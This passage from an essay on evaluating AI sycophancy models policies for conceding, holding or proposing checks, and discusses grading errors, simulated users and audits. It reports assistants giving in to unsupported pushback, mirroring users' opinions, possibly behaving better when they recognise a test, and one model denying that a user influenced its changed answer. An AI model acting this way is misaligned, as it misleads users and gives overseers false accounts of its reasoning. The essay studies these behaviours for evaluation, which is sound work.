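Why users change their minds also matters. *BeliefShift* (2026) proposes an Evidence Sensitivity Index to distinguish users who respond to evidence from those who drift because the model keeps nudging them. A user who orders the English part after measuring 68 mm is responding to evidence, while one who gives in after the assistant's fourth paragraph is drifting, even if they order the right part.

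### One hundred disputes

To see how these measures combine, suppose the assistant is right in 60 of 100 disputes and the user is right in the other 40. If the assistant always concedes, 40 disputes end with the right answer, and if it always holds its answer, 60 do. The third policy is to always propose a check. Assume the check is right 90% of the time, 70% of users complete it regardless of who is right, and the assistant holds its answer when they don't. The 70 completed checks then give 63 right answers, and holding in the other 30 disputes gives 18, for a total of 81.

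If *a* is the assistant's accuracy in disputes, *q* the accuracy of the check and *r* the completion rate, then

share ending right = *rq* + (1 − *r*)*a*

The improvement over always holding is *r*(*q* − *a*). The table changes one assumption at a time. For users who skip the check, the last column replaces holding with choosing the side more likely to be right.

| Assumption | Always concede | Always hold | Check, or else hold | Check, or else the likelier answer |
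|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 60 | 81 | 81 |
| Only 10% of users complete the check | 40 | 60 | 63 | 63 |
| The user is right in 56 | 56 | 44 | 76 | 80 |
| The user is right in 96 | 96 | 4 | 64 | 92 |
| The user is right in 3 | 3 | 97 | 92 | 92 |
| Each completed check costs 40% as much as a wrong answer | 40 | 60 | 53 | 53 |

Checking is the worse choice when one side is already more reliable than the check. In the row where the user is right in only 3 disputes, it also does harm, because people follow a check that is right 90% of the time over an answer that is right 97% of the time. An assistant that weighed the result correctly would keep its answer and be right in 97 disputes, but it would have wasted the users' effort. Evaluators should therefore consider the scores for checking and for updating afterwards together.

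When few users complete a check, proposing one helps less, but this doesn't reverse the ranking unless the proposal itself burdens users. Reading a proposal takes time even for users who ignore it. If reading it is 3% as bad as a wrong answer and completing the check is 10% as bad, checking beats holding only when more than 15% of users complete the check.

Averages can also hide a better policy. Suppose 50 of the disputes concern published standards, where the assistant is right in 45, and 50 concern the user's own belongings, where it is right in 15. If the assistant holds its position in the first group and concedes in the second, 80 disputes end with the right answer, without any checks. If it instead proposes the check only for the user's belongings, and concedes when the user skips it, 87 end with the right answer, with half as many completed checks as before. An evaluator should include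 a policy like this as a baseline. Otherwise, a system that proposes a check every time may look impressive only because the two alternatives are bad.

### Ways a test can mislead

Grading errors can be larger than the effects under study. Aamir and Bin Adil challenged trivia answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (September 2026). A common way to grade such replies is to search them for the right answer. But a model that gives in often repeats the answer it is abandoning, as in "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", so the search counts the reply as correct. Compared with a language model that judged the final answer, this method understated capitulation by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

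In a pilot, the judge appeared to mark all of Qwen's first answers as right, because the software that read its verdicts searched for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". Aamir and Bin Adil noticed the error because no model of that size gets every trivia question right. They didn't compare the corrected judge with a full set of human labels, so the 18 and 24 points are estimates.

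They also separated models that switched to a wrong answer from models that withdrew their answer without giving another, which Llama did in 8.2% of conversations and Qwen in 1.4%. A test of all three policies needs more categories, including hedging and proposing a check. Human graders can apply such categories fairly consistently. Three people who coded replies for Basta and colleagues agreed well on six categories, and even better on whether the model had conceded.

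Scripted pushback makes checks particularly hard to evaluate. In 16.9% of the conversations that Basta and colleagues ran, the model asked a clarifying question and the scripted user ignored it. An assistant that asks "What makes you think it's English?" gets no credit in such a test, and if the scripted user keeps insisting, the assistant may give in later and score worse than one that never asked.

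A language model can play the user instead and respond to what the assistant writes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants this way on 38 contested topics. The median assistant mirrored the user's side on 50% of topics when the simulated user asked for its opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a side without asking. Testing with only one style of user would not have revealed this difference.

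Simulated users don't always respond to arguments as real people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their minds. Each model played the original poster and judged whether each reply would change "their" view. Agreement with the real posters was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.079 and 0.178 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some models accepted too many arguments and others too few, and all of them became more resistant when they judged as observers instead. The forum's labels record what persuaded people, not necessarily what should have. But a simulated bicycle owner played by one of these models could be much easier or harder to convince than a real one, so the evaluator should compare a sample of simulated conversations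 with real ones.

Multiple-choice questions don't let the assistant say "I'd call it close to even" or include a check. They also encourage evaluators to set tight limits on reply length, which can reduce corrections more than they reduce capitulation. Free-text replies are harder to grade but closer to what users see.

A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a customer. Exam questions followed by a stock "Are you sure?" are easy to spot. Nogueira and colleagues showed their assistants only ordinary chat messages, which makes a test harder to recognise, but some of the assistants may still have recognised it. An evaluator can remove all personal details from real disputes, mix them with test disputes, and ask another model to pick out the tests. If that model can tell them apart, the assistant probably can too.

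Finally, the answer key may be wrong, and this matters more the better the assistant is. Suppose a key to 1,000 questions has 3% of its answers wrong, and the assistant's mistakes never match the key's. If the assistant gets 900 questions right, 27 of those will be marked wrong, along with its 100 real mistakes. About a fifth of the answers marked wrong are then right, and the assistant loses marks for defending them. If it gets 990 right, the share rises to three quarters. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, guards against this with a manual check that each question has only one answer and that two separate routes through the records lead to it. For the frames, that would mean measuring the thread as well as reading the stamp.

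### Auditing real conversations without a key

An audit of real conversations can start with the evidence each user gave, since nobody has established which answers were correct. Reviewers read each conversation up to the user's objection, with the assistant's next reply hidden. They write down what the user was in a position to know, what evidence the user gave, and whether the assistant should concede, hold its position or propose a check. They see the reply only afterwards, because a gracious "You're right" could persuade them that the user had made a good case.

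The auditor can then replay the conversation with one detail changed. For example, if the user reported the stamp "1.370 x 24", the auditor can remove the stamp and keep the objection. An assistant that concedes equally often in both versions isn't responding to the evidence. In another replay, the user says "Italian" after the assistant has said "English". Nogueira and colleagues do something similar by having simulated users argue each side of a topic. Some mirroring is reasonable here because owners know things about what they own, but the assistant shouldn't mirror a user's unsupported claim about a published standard. The auditor can also use Atwell and colleagues' method to check whether the assistant's confidence moved as far as its own assumptions require.

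Asking the assistant why it changed its answer is less useful. In 30.5% of cases where Ministral 8B gave up a right answer to a user who offered no evidence, it denied that the user's message had influenced it. Human coders also agreed with each other much less about these explanations than about whether a model had conceded.

For public facts, an auditor who doesn't know the answer can still find errors by checking whether the assistant concedes to users who make opposite claims. Suppose 200 users insist that the drive-side cup of an Italian shell unscrews clockwise and another 200 insist on anticlockwise. If the assistant finally agrees with 150 people in each group and disagrees with the other 50, it has told 200 people "clockwise" and 200 "anticlockwise", so half of its final answers are wrong whichever direction is correct.

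The correct answer to some disputes eventually becomes known. News reports settle claims about recent events, and a bicycle owner finds out whether a new part fits when it arrives. The auditor can choose a random sample of disputes, ask those users what happened and use the results to test the reviewers' judgments. The auditor should choose the sample before anyone knows the outcomes, because users who ordered the wrong part are more likely to write in than users whose part fitted.
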